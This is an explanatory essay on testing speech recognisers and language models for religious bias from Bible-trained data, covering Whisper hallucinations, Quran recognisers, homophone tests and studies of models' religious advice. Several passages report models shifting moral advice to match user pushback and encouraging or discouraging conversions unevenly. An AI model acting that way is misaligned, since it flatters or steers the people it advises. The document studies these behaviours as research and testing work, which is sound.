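Le Ferrand and colleagues note that the Bible translations in their speech experiments date from 2007 or later and that local religious organisations with Indigenous members helped produce them, which they think suggests "a degree of local agency". This is a fair reason not to treat every Bible translation as imposed by outsiders. But people who helped translate a Bible for their church didn't thereby agree to its use in a speech recogniser, and they can't speak for neighbours who follow another religion.

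A single vote could therefore hide the objections of a minority. It would be better to ask church members, followers of traditional religion and likely users separately, and to show them real outputs instead of a percentage. They should also see the mistakes of the model trained without the Bible, since they may have to choose between a model that sometimes mentions Jesus and one that mistranslates more often.

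## Testing with unclear or meaningless input

A tester can also look for a religious leaning by giving a translation or speech recognition model input with little or no meaning, so that it has to rely on wording it learned in training.

### Google Translate's prophecies

In July 2018, Reddit users shared religious and other odd messages that Google Translate had produced from nonsense. Motherboard, a technology site, reported that typing *dog* 19 times and translating it from Maori into English gave a message about "the end times and Jesus' return". Translating the repeated syllable *ag* from Somali gave phrases about the "sons of Gershon", the "name of the LORD" and cubits, an ancient unit of length. *Google Translate's AI Is Rendering Gibberish Into Spooky Religious Prophecies* (Kelleher, 2018) covered the story in Fortune on 21 July.

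Justin Burr, a Google spokesperson, told Motherboard that the system was generating nonsense because it had been given nonsense. He denied some users' suspicion that it used private messages. One translation disappeared from the service after Motherboard sent it to Google as an example.

Alexander Rush, then at Harvard, told Motherboard that a neural translation model learns to produce something resembling human language whatever input it receives, so very unfamiliar input can lead to fluent text unrelated to it. Sean Colbath of BBN Technologies added that Somali, Hawaiian and Maori, the languages with the strangest results, have little translated text. He said Google might have used the Bible to train its models for these languages, and a model given unfamiliar input could then reproduce some of its text.

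Google did not confirm this, and Burr declined to say whether the training data included religious texts, so the evidence for this explanation comes only from the outputs. The Somali outputs are fairly good evidence because Motherboard matched them to particular verses. Exodus 27:18 mentions a hundred cubits, and Numbers 3:18 names the sons of Gershon.

The Maori message is weaker evidence that the Bible was the source, because it also mentions the Doomsday Clock at three minutes to midnight. The clock dates from 1947 and was set to that time in 2015 and 2016, so a modern religious website is a more likely source.

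We also don't know how often meaningless input produced religious output. Users shared the eeriest results, and one garbled Somali input in the same article produced the nonreligious sentence "It is a great way to make it so much better".

### What recognisers write when nobody speaks

The equivalent of *dog dog dog* for a speech recogniser is a recording without speech, because any words the model outputs then come almost entirely from its text prior. Scoring is simple because the correct transcript is empty.

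*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) tested several versions of Whisper on 1,810 such clips. The table shows how often each version wrote words. The last column, from a separate test with synthetic speech, shows how often each version correctly transcribed a phrase that was in the audio.

| Model | Room tone (42 clips) | Music (600) | Other sounds (1,168) | Spoken phrases recovered |
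|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 61.9% | 97.0% | 89.9% | 69.8% |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 59.5% | 96.7% | 80.7% | 68.0% |
| Malaysian version of turbo | 16.7% | 31.0% | 9.3% | 41.1% |

If a lone full stop also counts as output, both of the original models wrote something on every clip.

*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) reports a lower rate of 40.3% for large-v3 on 301,317 files. Different recordings or settings probably explain the gap. For example, Zolkepli turned off Whisper's usual fallback, which tries again when a transcript looks bad.

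#### Recurring phrases

The invented text is repetitive. On 4,421 real recordings without speech, 53.6% of what large-v3 wrote exactly matched an entry in a list of known inventions that Zolkepli compiled from four public sources. Typical entries are "thank you for watching" and the Russian for "to be continued".

Some of the phrases that Whisper produces from silence almost certainly come from subtitles in its training data. *The Sound of Silence* (Healy, 2025) collects users' reports that Whisper transcribes silence in Arabic as "Translation by Nancy Qunqar" and in German as a subtitling credit for the broadcaster ZDF, dated 2017. One user suggests that this happens because subtitlers put their names at the end of a video, where there is often only music, applause or silence. OpenAI has not released the training data, so outsiders can't check it for these phrases, but a dated credit is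 hard to explain unless Whisper was trained on subtitles.

When given silence, Whisper writes text that tended to accompany silence in its training data, not the most common sentence in that data. A Bible-trained decoder might behave differently, because nearly all of its training clips contain someone reading a verse. With almost no examples of an empty transcript, it might begin a verse. The tester should therefore compare its output with the most common verse openings in the training text, such as "And he said to them", as well as with a list of religious words.

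#### Religious phrases

The published lists contain little religious language. Among the most frequent phrases that Barański and colleagues report, only "oh my god", with a share of 0.69%, contains a religious word. In web videos this is usually an exclamation, but a program that searched for *god* would count it, which could make the model trained on web videos appear to be the more religious one.

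Rarer religious phrases could still exist. Zolkepli's list has 40,891 entries in 100 languages, and about nine in ten of those considered for speech synthesis had occurred only once. The list is public, so native speakers could search it for religious wording, starting with languages that have few subtitled videos. None of these studies tested a Bible-trained recogniser, so they don't show what one would output when given silence.

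#### Models that have learned to stay quiet

The Malaysian model in the table produces less text because its developers trained it on recordings without speech, paired with empty transcripts. It also missed far more real phrases. Zolkepli concludes that it had learned to avoid producing text rather than to recognise silence.

For a fair comparison, the Bible-trained model and the comparison model need to be trained on the same number of clips without speech, or on none. Otherwise, the model trained on more of these clips may produce less scripture from noise only because it produces less text of any kind.

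The same study suggests a remedy if a Bible-trained model invents verses. Zolkepli fine-tuned large-v3 in 33 pairs of runs. Both runs in each pair included speechless clips, and one also included synthetic speech containing the stock phrases. Adding the synthetic speech reduced invented text on real speechless recordings in 31 pairs, and in 32 it helped the model recover the phrases when they were spoken. A developer could similarly combine speechless clips with recordings of real religious speech, so that the model doesn't learn to omit *Jesus* when somebody says it.

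### Why CTC models write fragments and decoders write sentences

A decoder builds on its own earlier words and continues until it produces an end marker. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) switched off the self-attention heads in Whisper's decoder one at a time. These heads relate each new piece of text to the earlier ones. Three of the 20 accounted for over 75% of the invented text on a set of city noises, which suggests that the decoder is largely responsible for it.

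A CTC model can output blanks over silence. In noise it may pick up stray letters, but it can't use them to complete a phrase. Suppose that, given noise, a CTC model has an independent 80% chance of writing each character of "and it came to pass". It would write all 19 correctly only 1.4% of the time ($0.8^{19} \approx 0.014$), and would usually produce something like "and it cme to pas". A decoder that has already written "and it came" may give each of the last two words a probability of 90%, so it would finish the phrase 81% of the time.

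These numbers are invented, and the characters aren't really independent, but results for Ghanaian languages show the same contrast. In *Benchmarking and Domain Adaptation of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR)*, a CTC model for Ewe got 60.8% of the words in Bible readings wrong but only 17.9% of the characters, so many of the wrong words must have been nearly right. Gemma 3n, a language model that accepts audio, had a character error rate of 199.1% on the Ewe readings because it wrote long stretches of unrelated text. Unlike the CTC model, it wasn't fine-tuned on Ewe, so the two models differ in more than design. The team didn't count religious words in either model's output.

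A word list would therefore find more religion in a decoder's output than in a CTC model's, even if both leaned equally towards scripture. To catch fragments such as *jesu* or *propet*, the tester could build two tables of letter sequences, one from scripture and one from an equal amount of everyday text, and calculate

$$s = \frac{1}{n} \log \frac{P_{\text{scripture}}(y)}{P_{\text{everyday}}(y)}$$

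for each output $y$ of $n$ characters. A positive score means that the letters look more like scripture. The score also picks up old spellings and narrative style, so it's best for choosing which fragments a native speaker should read.

### Quran recognisers and the expected verse

A recogniser that has learned a sacred text very well might write the correct verse even when the speaker gets it wrong. This matters to developers of apps for people memorising the Quran, because an app can't point out a mistake that its recogniser has already corrected.

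The model card for *Quran Phoneme Zipformer* says that when someone misrecites a verse to an ordinary Quran recogniser, "the mistake vanishes" because the recogniser's language model has learned the text. This mechanism is plausible, but the card gives no measurements. *A Critical Review of the Need for Knowledge-Centric Evaluation of Quranic Recitation* (2025) lists "prevents non-canonical word sequences" as an advantage of one type of language model.

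The card's results also show how much matching against a fixed text can reduce errors. The model outputs speech sounds and gets 11.63% of them wrong. A program then looks up the verse that best matches the sounds, after which only 5.83% of the words are wrong. The word error rate would normally be higher than the sound error rate, since one wrong sound can make a whole word wrong. The lookup removes the recogniser's errors, but it would also remove many of the reciter's, because it doesn't distinguish between the two.

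#### Without a language model

It is less clear whether the recogniser itself corrects mistakes. Abdelfttah, Khalil and Abbas (2025), in *Automatic Pronunciation Error Detection and Correction of the Holy Quran's Learners*, trained a CTC model on expert recitations and left out a language model to capture "what the user actually said". It got 0.54% of the speech sounds wrong for experts and 5.8% for learners. However, the learner test has 159 clips of a single verse, 120 of them with female voices, whereas all the training reciters were men. The error rate also doesn't show whether the model's wrong outputs were the sounds the verse should have had. The team reports one mispronounced *n* that the model missed, but notes that people also find this mistake hard to hear.

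Another set of CTC models sometimes seemed to fall back on verses from their training data. *A Comparative Study of Pretrained Transformer Models for Quranic ASR* (Hossain, Islam and Obaidellah, 2026) reports that its models confused short verses with similar intonation because brief clips gave them too little context. The paper gives no rate for these errors, and mistaking one verse for another is different from correcting a slip. Its best model got 8% of the words wrong, but the study split the data by clip, so the training set probably included other people's recitations of the test verses, and some of the model's accuracy may come from having learned the text in training.

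There is also evidence that deviations from the verse often survive in transcripts. In *What Counts as a Mistake?* (Al Mdfaa, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2026), a reviewer compared 100 transcripts from a commercial recogniser with the verses learners were reciting, and marked 62 substitutions and 26 omissions. The labels don't show whether the learner or the recogniser caused each one. The reviewer also worked only from the transcripts, and so could not see any slips the recogniser had corrected.

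Nobody seems to have measured how often Quran recognisers transcribe the expected verse when the reciter says something different. This would be easy to test. A reciter would deliberately change one word in each of a few hundred verses, a listener would confirm each change, and the tester would count how often the transcript contains the original word.

The same test would work for the Bible, with lines such as "Blessed are the pacemakers" or "In the beginning was the world". The speakers should also read altered lines from the comparison model's training books. If each model restores only lines from its own training text, and about equally often, the cause is memorisation rather than anything particular to religion.

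### Preparing the test recordings

One can apply the same idea to everyday speech in four ways, running every recording through both the Bible-trained model and the comparison model.

1. *Silence.* The tester uses digital silence and the faint background sound of empty rooms, in clips of several lengths. Zolkepli combined six background levels with seven durations. Length matters because, as *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) notes, Barański and colleagues found that it affected how often Whisper invented text.
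2. *Noise at graded levels.* The tester adds noise to everyday sentences in steps, from clear speech to noise alone. Traffic or steady hiss would work. Background conversation wouldn't, because it contains real words, and neither would hymns.
3. *Speech played backwards.* This keeps the voice and much of the sound of speech but removes the words. It would show whether a model needs something speech-like before it starts inventing text. Somebody should listen to the clips first, since a reversed word can happen to sound like a real one.
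4. *Homophones and near-homophones.* These go in sentences where both the religious and the ordinary word make sense.

For the second test, the usual measure of noise is the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels:

$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\text{power of the speech}}{\text{power of the noise}}.$$

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 decibels, the speech and the noise are equally strong, and at −10 the noise has ten times the power of the speech. Testing in steps of 5 decibels from 20 down to −10 would probably cover the range from a recording made with a good microphone to speech that people can't follow.

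#### Choosing the word pairs

"They argued about the profit for an hour" is a good test sentence because *prophet* would fit just as well, whereas the context in "The company's profit rose" rules out *prophet*. *Altar* and *alter* rarely fit the same sentence because one is a noun and the other a verb. *Soul* and *sole* are easier to use, for example in "there was something wrong with his sole".

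In a neutral sentence, neither spelling of an exact homophone pair such as "prophet" and "profit" is wrong, so the tester should compare how often each model writes the religious word rather than their error rates. Both words must also appear in both sets of training transcripts. If the secular books never mention a prophet, a difference may only mean that the model trained on them didn't learn to spell the word.

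For near-homophones, speakers should record both versions, such as "she was worried about his faith" and "she was worried about his face". A model that often turns *face* into *faith* but rarely does the reverse leans measurably toward the religious word, provided that the comparison model doesn't do the same. Languages with regular spelling have few exact homophones, so their tests would consist mostly of near-homophones. In Spanish, for example, *misa* ("mass") and *mesa* ("table") differ by one vowel, and either fits after "I don't like this".

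### Plotting religious output against noise

The main chart should plot the share of wrong and added words that are religious against the signal-to-noise ratio, from clear speech to noise alone, with one line for each model.

A second chart should show how many words each model outputs at each noise level. As noise increases, a CTC model's false religious words may become more common and then disappear because the model outputs almost nothing. A decoder may keep producing words even at the highest noise level. Without the second chart, a model that outputs almost nothing could be mistaken for one with no religious leaning.

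The explanations predict different patterns:

| Explanation | Clear speech | Heavy noise | Noise or silence alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical over-production | Small gap between the models | Wider gap, mainly from words that sound like what was said | Religious words from a decoder, little from a CTC model |
| Religious contamination | Small gap | Phrases that don't resemble the speech | Longer passages traceable to scripture, mainly from a decoder |
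| Lower accuracy only | More wrong words of all kinds | Even more wrong words, but the same religious share as the comparison model | No religious excess |

Worldview shift isn't in the table because a recogniser makes no statements of its own.

One model may transcribe noisy speech more accurately than the other. If the Bible-trained model makes as many errors at 10 decibels as the other does at 5, comparing them at the same noise level is misleading. Redrawing the chart with word error rate on the horizontal axis lets the tester compare them at equal error rates. A gap that remains is better evidence of a religious leaning.

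Loops can also distort the counts. Zolkepli gave Whisper audio clips in which a word or phrase repeated a known number of times, and in the worst 5% of cases the turbo version wrote at least 18 times as many repeats as there were. One clip transcribed as *amen* 200 times would dominate the total, so each religious word or phrase should count only once per clip. The significance test should group all the noisy versions of a sentence into one block.

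### When a leaning under noise matters

A model could transcribe static as scripture but never produce scripture in a normal conversation. Whether users would notice depends on how often they give it such audio. If a Bible-trained decoder wrote religious text for 20% of speechless clips, and 1% of a service's clips had no speech, 0.2% of the transcripts would be affected. A program that first removed 90% of the speechless clips would reduce this to 0.02%.

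How often large-v3 loops or writes words when there is no speech varies widely between audio collections. Zolkepli found such failures on 54.70% of clips from a noisy YouTube collection, 2.94% from recorded meetings and 0.01% from clean read speech. Adding two seconds of room tone before and after each spoken phrase did little harm, lowering the share of phrases the model recovered from 69.8% to 68.5%.

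Homophones occur in clear, ordinary speech, so a model that writes *prophet* in a neutral sentence about profit could make the same mistake when transcribing a real meeting. A religious bias with homophones therefore deserves more weight than one that appears only when the input is silent.

The silence problem would also affect some people more than others. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran Whisper on more than 13,000 clips of speech by people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often causes long pauses. About 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, and the rate was higher for speakers who paused longer. If a Bible-trained decoder filled pauses with scripture, it would be most likely to add verses to the transcripts of people who find it hardest to speak, and perhaps to object to the errors.

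## Testing for beliefs in systems that compose text

Only a system that composes its own sentences, in practice a language model or a voice assistant built on one, can show a shift in worldview. If a speech recogniser fills a pause with a Bible verse, that is a transcription error rather than a statement of belief.

Bible recordings can affect a system that composes text in only a few ways. In many voice assistants, the recogniser and the language model are separate programs with separate training data, so Bible readings used to train the recogniser can change the assistant's answers only by changing how it transcribes the user's question. A developer can also train a single network on speech and text together, in which case the verses become part of the text it learns from. Finally, the language model may have learned a small language mainly from Bible text, because there is little other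 text in that language on the web.

Nobody seems to have published a test of beliefs for either kind of system. The closest evidence comes from models trained on written text, mostly in English, and much of that evidence concerns politics.

### Training text and stated opinions

In OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) gave the company's language model GPT-2 the words "God is", collected at least 100 continuations and sorted them by hand. They found a strong association with Christianity. One continuation quoted Calvin and another described the Holy Spirit, though others turned to Nietzsche or video games. The versions with 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters didn't differ significantly.

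The team tentatively suggested that GPT-2's training text contained more Christian writing than writing from other religions. That text came from web pages linked on Reddit, where English dominates. The explanation is plausible, but the team didn't compare GPT-2 with a model trained on less Christian text. The prompt "God is" also makes Christian text more likely, since English sermons often open with it. If a model continued "Allah is" with Islamic phrases, that would show it had learned which words go together, but wouldn't show that it held Islamic beliefs.

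The same report includes an experiment by Newhouse, Blazakis and McGuffie of the Middlebury Institute, who did change the training text. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, Marxist-Leninist, anarchist and jihadist. They then prompted each version with "The greatest danger facing the world today is" and generated about 50 outputs. When they read the outputs, they found clear divisions along ideological lines.

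In one exception, the white supremacist version produced a passage about the need to destroy the power of Christianity. The researchers think this happened because white supremacist writers also set out their opponents' arguments, and the model didn't always distinguish these from the writers' own. The New Testament likewise quotes the devil, the Pharisees and Pontius Pilate as well as Jesus, so a model fine-tuned on it could produce statements that the book condemns.

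#### The Moral Choice Machine

Another early study compared the moral associations in different kinds of text, including scripture. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2020), in *The Moral Choice Machine*, used a sentence encoder, a network that turns sentences into embeddings but writes nothing itself. For an action such as *kill people*, they embedded the question "Should I kill people?" along with a positive and a negative answer, and calculated

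$$\text{bias} = \cos(\text{yes}, \text{question}) - \cos(\text{no}, \text{question}).$$

A positive score means the question lies closer to "yes". They averaged the score over ten forms of the question, such as "Is it okay to" and "Is it polite to". They retrained the encoder on several collections of text and each time ranked the same actions from 1 (most approved) to about 125 (least approved).

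| Action | Religious and constitutional texts | News, 2008–09 | Books, 1510–1699 | Books, 1800–99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to church | 11 | 27 | 110 | 57 |
| Travel to Germany | 2 | 45 | 21 | 32 |
| Kill people | 67 | 84 | 75 | 122 |
| Be moral | 121 | 53 | 19 | 113 |

Churchgoing ranked higher after training on the religious and constitutional texts than after training on any other collection, as one would expect if scripture had shaped the associations. But that collection combines the Bible with the Quran, Mormon and Buddhist texts, and the constitutions of 193 countries, so the Bible's own effect is unknown.

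The other ranks also cast doubt on this one. *Travel to Germany* came second, although the phrase doesn't occur in those texts, and *kill people* ranked well above *be moral*. Churchgoing ranked near the bottom for books from 1510 to 1699, although much of what English printers produced in that period was religious. Schramowski and colleagues also report that pleasant adjectives can wrongly raise the score. *Harm people* scored −0.058, but harming "good, nice, friendly, positive, lovely, sweet and funny people" scored +0.019.

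#### Continued training on partisan text

A controlled experiment on politics gives better evidence. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) took two existing models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, and continued training each on six collections of about the same size: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning texts from the news and from Reddit. They then used the political compass test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that gives a social and an economic score, each from −10 to 10.

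The models generally shifted toward the political leaning of the text they were trained on. The largest shift the team singles out came from training RoBERTa on left-leaning Reddit posts, which moved its social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most shifts were much smaller. For RoBERTa, the Reddit collections changed the social score by an average of 1.60 points and the news collections by 0.64. Training on more text, or on the same text more times, didn't push the scores to the extremes.

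This design is close to what a test of scripture's effect needs, because each model started from the same point and only the added text differed. The subject matter is less comparable, because partisan posts contain arguments about the issues in the questionnaire, whereas much of the New Testament is narrative and doesn't address many modern questions. RoBERTa also doesn't compose replies. It filled in the blank in "I ___ with this statement", and the team compared the probabilities of words such as *agree* and *oppose*.

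The leaning also appeared in a task that didn't involve giving an opinion. Feng and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech. On hate speech against Christians, the version earlier trained on right-leaning news scored 89.6, and the version trained on left-leaning news scored 87.8. On hate speech against Black people, the right-leaning version scored lower, at 88.8 against 89.9. These differences are small, but a tester could use similar tasks to look for religious leanings that don't appear in a model's explicit statements.

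#### Opinions across whole training sets

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled documents from the training data of three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They classified each document's position on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state, then measured the models' own positions on the same issues. The two sets of positions had a correlation of 0.88.

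If that figure rests on eight points, one per issue, its 95% interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.98. The positions in the different training sets were very similar, so the study can't show that a model trained on different opinions would express different ones. The pattern could also have another explanation, such as some positions being easier to defend in writing. The result is consistent with Feng's experiment but is weaker evidence of causation.

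### Languages whose web text is largely biblical

A shift towards scripture is most likely where scripture makes up most of the training text. According to *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a large collection of web text for training language models, 1,320 of the collection's 1,868 combinations of language and script take more than half of their documents from Bible or Wikipedia websites. Most of these documents come from Bible sites, including bible.is, the source of many of the speech recordings, and jw.org, the website of the Jehovah's Witnesses.

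A model trained only on such a collection would have little except scripture to draw on when answering an everyday question. In practice, developers train one model on many languages, and it can carry over what it learned from English. When writing in a small language, it might use biblical phrasing but give much the same advice as it does in English.

The *FineWeb2* figures would allow a fairly easy test. A tester could choose 30 languages in which the Bible's share of the text ranges from almost nothing to almost everything, then ask one multilingual model the same questions in each. A steady rise in religious answers as the Bible's share increases would suggest an effect. But languages with a high Bible share also have less text overall, so the model probably performs worse in them. Their speakers may also be more religious than average, in which case the secular documents will mention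 God more often too.

A model's answers can depend on the language of the question. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports that wording that emphasised particular moral values shifted models' judgements differently in different languages. It also reports only scattered and inconsistent links between the models' decisions and the values of people who speak those languages. A difference between a model's answers in English and in Yoruba is therefore weak evidence about the effect of training on Bible readings.

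A more convincing test would adapt Feng's design. The tester would take a multilingual model, continue training one copy on a New Testament and another on the same amount of secular text in the same language, and question both. A New Testament has only about 180,000 words, so the tester might have to repeat it many times to see any effect. With that much repetition, the test would not measure the effect of scripture in an ordinary training set.

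### Opinion surveys and their wording

A survey is the simplest way to test a model for beliefs, but the wording of the questions can change the answers. A model that tends to agree with any statement in a prompt may agree with both "prayer can cure illness" and "prayer cannot cure illness".

Ceron and colleagues dealt with this by testing each statement many times. They used 239 statements from websites that help European voters choose a party. Each statement had six versions, including a negation and one with the opposite meaning, and they combined each version with 12 sets of instructions. They sampled 30 answers to each of a statement's 72 prompts, for a total of 2,160.

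A tester could score religious beliefs the same way:

$$\text{stance} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j r_j.$$

Here $r_j$ is the response to version $j$, from −1 for disagreement to 1 for agreement, and $a_j$ is 1 if agreeing with that version expresses the belief and −1 if agreeing with it denies the belief. A model that agrees with both statements about prayer scores $(1 \times 1 + (-1) \times 1)/2 = 0$, while one that agrees with the first and disagrees with the second scores 1.

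A score of zero can mean that the model gave contradictory answers or that it explained each time that believers and doctors disagree. The tester should also report how often the model contradicted itself and how often it declined to take a side. Even 2,160 answers about prayer concern only one belief, so they don't count as 2,160 independent observations.

Forced choice creates a related problem, because a model that can only answer "agree" or "disagree" has to take a position it might never express in a conversation. Letting it answer freely avoids this, but the tester then has to classify the answers. Feng and colleagues used a program for this step, and it was right for 97% of the responses that took a clear position. Small models often don't take one. When GPT-2 was given a statement that mothers' first duty is to be homemakers, it replied with a remark about women entrepreneurs and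 hiring. A Bible-trained model for a small language might be no better at answering questions, and a tester could mistake an irrelevant verse in its output for a belief.

### Knowing a doctrine and giving advice based on it

Open-ended questions about everyday problems are closer than surveys to how people use an assistant. Surveys also tend to mix a model's knowledge of a religion with its recommendations to someone who hasn't mentioned one, and open-ended questions can separate the two.

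*FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, September 2026) shows how large that difference can be. It contains 555 dilemmas for eight traditions: Sunni Islam, Judaism, Buddhism, Taoism, three branches of Christianity and a secular tradition based on Western philosophy. Five models answered each dilemma under three conditions: with no information about the user's tradition, with a single line saying that the user was a practising member, and with a page of guidance from the tradition. After the first answer, the user pushed back, for example by flattering the model or asking it to set religion aside.

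Two models, one of them also among the five tested, scored the answers from −1 (advice that goes against the user's tradition) to 1 (advice that a wise companion from the tradition would endorse). When nobody mentioned a religion, the models mostly gave what the team calls "secular therapeutic" advice, treating religious rules as options and guilt as something to relieve. The traditions' average scores differed by up to 0.55 points in these cases. Naming the user's faith reduced this range to 0.31 and raised the score for Sunni Islam by about half a point.

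In one Catholic dilemma, a user had to make medical decisions for a dying father in a place where assisted dying is legal. Told that the user was a practising Catholic, GPT-5.6 Terra ruled out assisted dying, recommended palliative care and suggested calling a priest. When the user asked it to set the faith aside, it replied that the father's own choice would carry great weight in secular medical ethics. Its score fell from 1 to −1. The model could present both positions well and gave whichever one the user asked for, so neither answer shows that it holds a Catholic or a secular belief.

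To look for a worldview shift, a tester should therefore concentrate on questions that don't mention religion. These examples are invented:

| User's question | Model's answer | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| What does the New Testament say about healing? | Jesus and the apostles heal the sick | Knowledge of the text |
| I'm a practising Christian. Should I pray for my sick brother? | Yes, and ask your church to pray too | Adapting to the user |
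| My brother has been ill for weeks. What could help? | Some people find comfort in prayer | A mention of religion |
| My brother has been ill for weeks. What could help? | Pray, because God heals the faithful | A religious belief, if the pattern is consistent |

Deciding what counts as a religious answer is harder for moral questions. For their Protestant dilemmas, Kadous and colleagues compared the pastoral advice of seven Protestant traditions and found that it was identical on 78% of the questions. On the rest, a model could give an answer that fits one Protestant tradition but that other Protestants would reject. Many people without a religion would also give Christian advice such as forgiving a brother or feeding a hungry neighbour. A tester could count the reasons the model gives as well as its advice.

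### Swapping one religion for another

A tester can also change only the religion in a question. In an early example, Abid and colleagues (2021) did this with GPT-3, another OpenAI model. When a prompt mentioned Muslims, 66% of the continuations referred to violence, compared with 5% to 15% for other religions. This reflects what people had written about Muslims, which can be the opposite of what Muslims write.

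*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, May 2026) cites that finding and applies the same idea to advice about conversion. The researchers tested 20 models from eight families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. Each model received messages from a user who had belonged to one religion "for my entire life" and now felt drawn to another. The messages covered all 182 ordered pairs of 14 religious and nonreligious identities, producing 3,640 answers.

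GPT 5.4 rated each answer from 1, for strongly discouraging the change, to 7, for strongly encouraging it. Six people rated 28 of the answers as a check, and in 88% of the comparisons the model's rating was within a point of theirs. For each religion $r$, the team compared the average rating for joining it with the average for leaving it:

$$\Delta_r = \bar{J}_r - \bar{L}_r.$$

If a model treats conversions in both directions alike, this is zero for every religion.

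#### The size of the differences

No model was fully symmetrical. On average, the models favoured Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism, and disfavoured Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. All 20 leaned towards joining the Catholic Church and towards leaving Jehovah's Witnesses. A model's odds of encouraging someone to leave were 58% higher for Jehovah's Witnesses than for Catholics, and its odds of encouraging someone to join were 67% lower.

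Results for most other religions differed between models. The average for Buddhism was nearly even only because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured it while Grok 4.20, GPT 5.4 and others disfavoured it. Grok's answers showed the strongest preferences. Its answer to a Catholic drawn to Buddhism scored 2 and warned against "spiritual tourism", while its answer to a Buddhist drawn to Catholicism scored 7 and suggested that the feeling might be grace.

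To check the effect of wording, the team varied how certain the user was, how important the old religion had been and whether the family approved, using three models and four religions. The ratings changed, but the religions kept roughly the same relative positions. That is reassuring, although every version was still a short message in English about changing religion.

#### Why the team doesn't call this bias

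Israelsen and colleagues don't say whether the differences reflect bias, because religions themselves differ. Some don't seek converts, some demand more of their members, and leaving some can mean losing one's family. A warning about shunning may be useful to someone considering joining the Jehovah's Witnesses. The team argues only that a model should treat religions consistently, and says that either encouraging or questioning every conversion would be defensible.

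We can't learn much from these results about the effect of scripture, since the companies keep most of their training data secret and the models differ in many other ways. The results count against a simple theory that models favour whichever religion supplied the most text. Jehovah's Witnesses publish in an enormous number of languages, yet every model disfavoured joining them. In English, text *about* the group, including accounts by former members, may matter more than text the group publishes.

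When an agnostic user felt drawn to the Latter-day Saints, DeepSeek Chat v3.1 replied as a member of the church, writing "we believe in continuing revelation". The model might also write as a Sikh to a user drawn to Sikhism, so a tester needs to check whether it writes as a believer for every religion before treating this answer as a statement of belief.

A comparison model would help separate bias from real differences between religions, because the drawbacks of joining a religion are the same whichever model gives the advice. If a Bible-trained model and its comparison model both have a $\Delta$ of −2 for Jehovah's Witnesses, the Bible training hasn't changed that figure. But if $\Delta$ for evangelical Protestants is 0.2 in the comparison model and 1.0 in the Bible-trained one, real differences between the religions can't explain the rise of 0.8. The tester would still have to check that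 the rise exceeds the variation between training runs.

### Detecting a change without knowing its direction

A company could also change a deployed assistant without telling anyone. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, adapted a statistical method for noticing this from the outside. It works like this:

1. The auditor asks a model a fixed set of open questions about religion several times and saves the answers.
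2. Later, the auditor asks the same questions again.
3. A program turns every answer into an embedding, averages each batch and calculates the cosine similarity of the two averages.
4. It shuffles the answers to each question between the batches many times. If few of the shuffled batches are as dissimilar as the real ones, something has probably changed.

To simulate steering, researchers added religious statements to the system prompt, the hidden instructions a company gives a model before each conversation. One statement told the model it was a Christian who believed the Bible was true. For each of three models, the researchers made 77 comparisons with such a change and 23 without. Their method detected 73 of the 77 changes in each of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and 76 in Claude Sonnet 4, with one false alarm per model.

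Kröger and Barkett got these results with blunt instructions and did not test changes to training data. The method also doesn't show what changed, and it is so sensitive that even spelling mistakes in a system prompt can trigger it. It would almost certainly flag two models trained on different books, whatever the books said about God. An auditor could use it to decide when to look more closely, but people would then have to read the answers.

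A tester could make the method more informative by training several copies of each model. If answers about religion differ much more between the Bible-trained and secular copies than among copies of the same model, the training text has had some effect on those answers. The tester could then use the surveys and open questions to find out whether that effect is a belief or just a style of writing.

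### The lack of a neutral baseline

These tests can show that two models differ, but not which is neutral. *FaithfulBench* always scores advice against the user's own tradition, so a score of zero doesn't mean the advice is neutral. The secular advice that many people would consider impartial scored below zero in the two traditions with the strictest rules.

Public opinion isn't neutral either, and the result depends on which public a model is compared with. Kadous and colleagues cite Durmus and colleagues (2023), who found that one model's default answers were closer to survey responses from the United States and parts of Europe and South America than to those from elsewhere. They also cite Wingate and colleagues (2026), who found that when models answer ethical questions, they mention religion less often than American adults expect. If training on scripture made a model mention religion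 more often, it might move closer to what American adults expect and further from what people in a more secular country expect.

The comparison model avoids some of this difficulty because the tester only has to determine whether scripture changed the answers. If 2% of the comparison model's answers give a religious reason and 8% of the Bible-trained model's answers do, scripture has had an effect, whatever the right percentage is. Whether 8% is too much is a decision for the people who will use the system, as it was for the Guarani translator.

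### What later training can hide

Companies rarely release a language model straight after pretraining, the first stage of its training. They usually train it further on examples of good answers and on human preferences between answers, which is called post-training. This can teach the model to give balanced replies about religion, so a leaning from pretraining may remain but seldom appear.

Israelsen and colleagues report research which found that, even after fine-tuning to correct GPT-3's openly biased answers about Muslims, the bias returned when a prompt used common Muslim names instead of the word *Muslim*. A tester who asks only direct questions about God could likewise miss a religious leaning that appears in advice about marriage or illness.

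Post-training doesn't always change much. Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 3's political positions after pretraining persisted through the later stages. About 2.5% of post-training documents were political, compared with 5.4% of pretraining documents. But Israelsen and colleagues suspect, though they didn't test it, that post-training explains much of the difference between companies' models, since those models probably learned from broadly similar web text.

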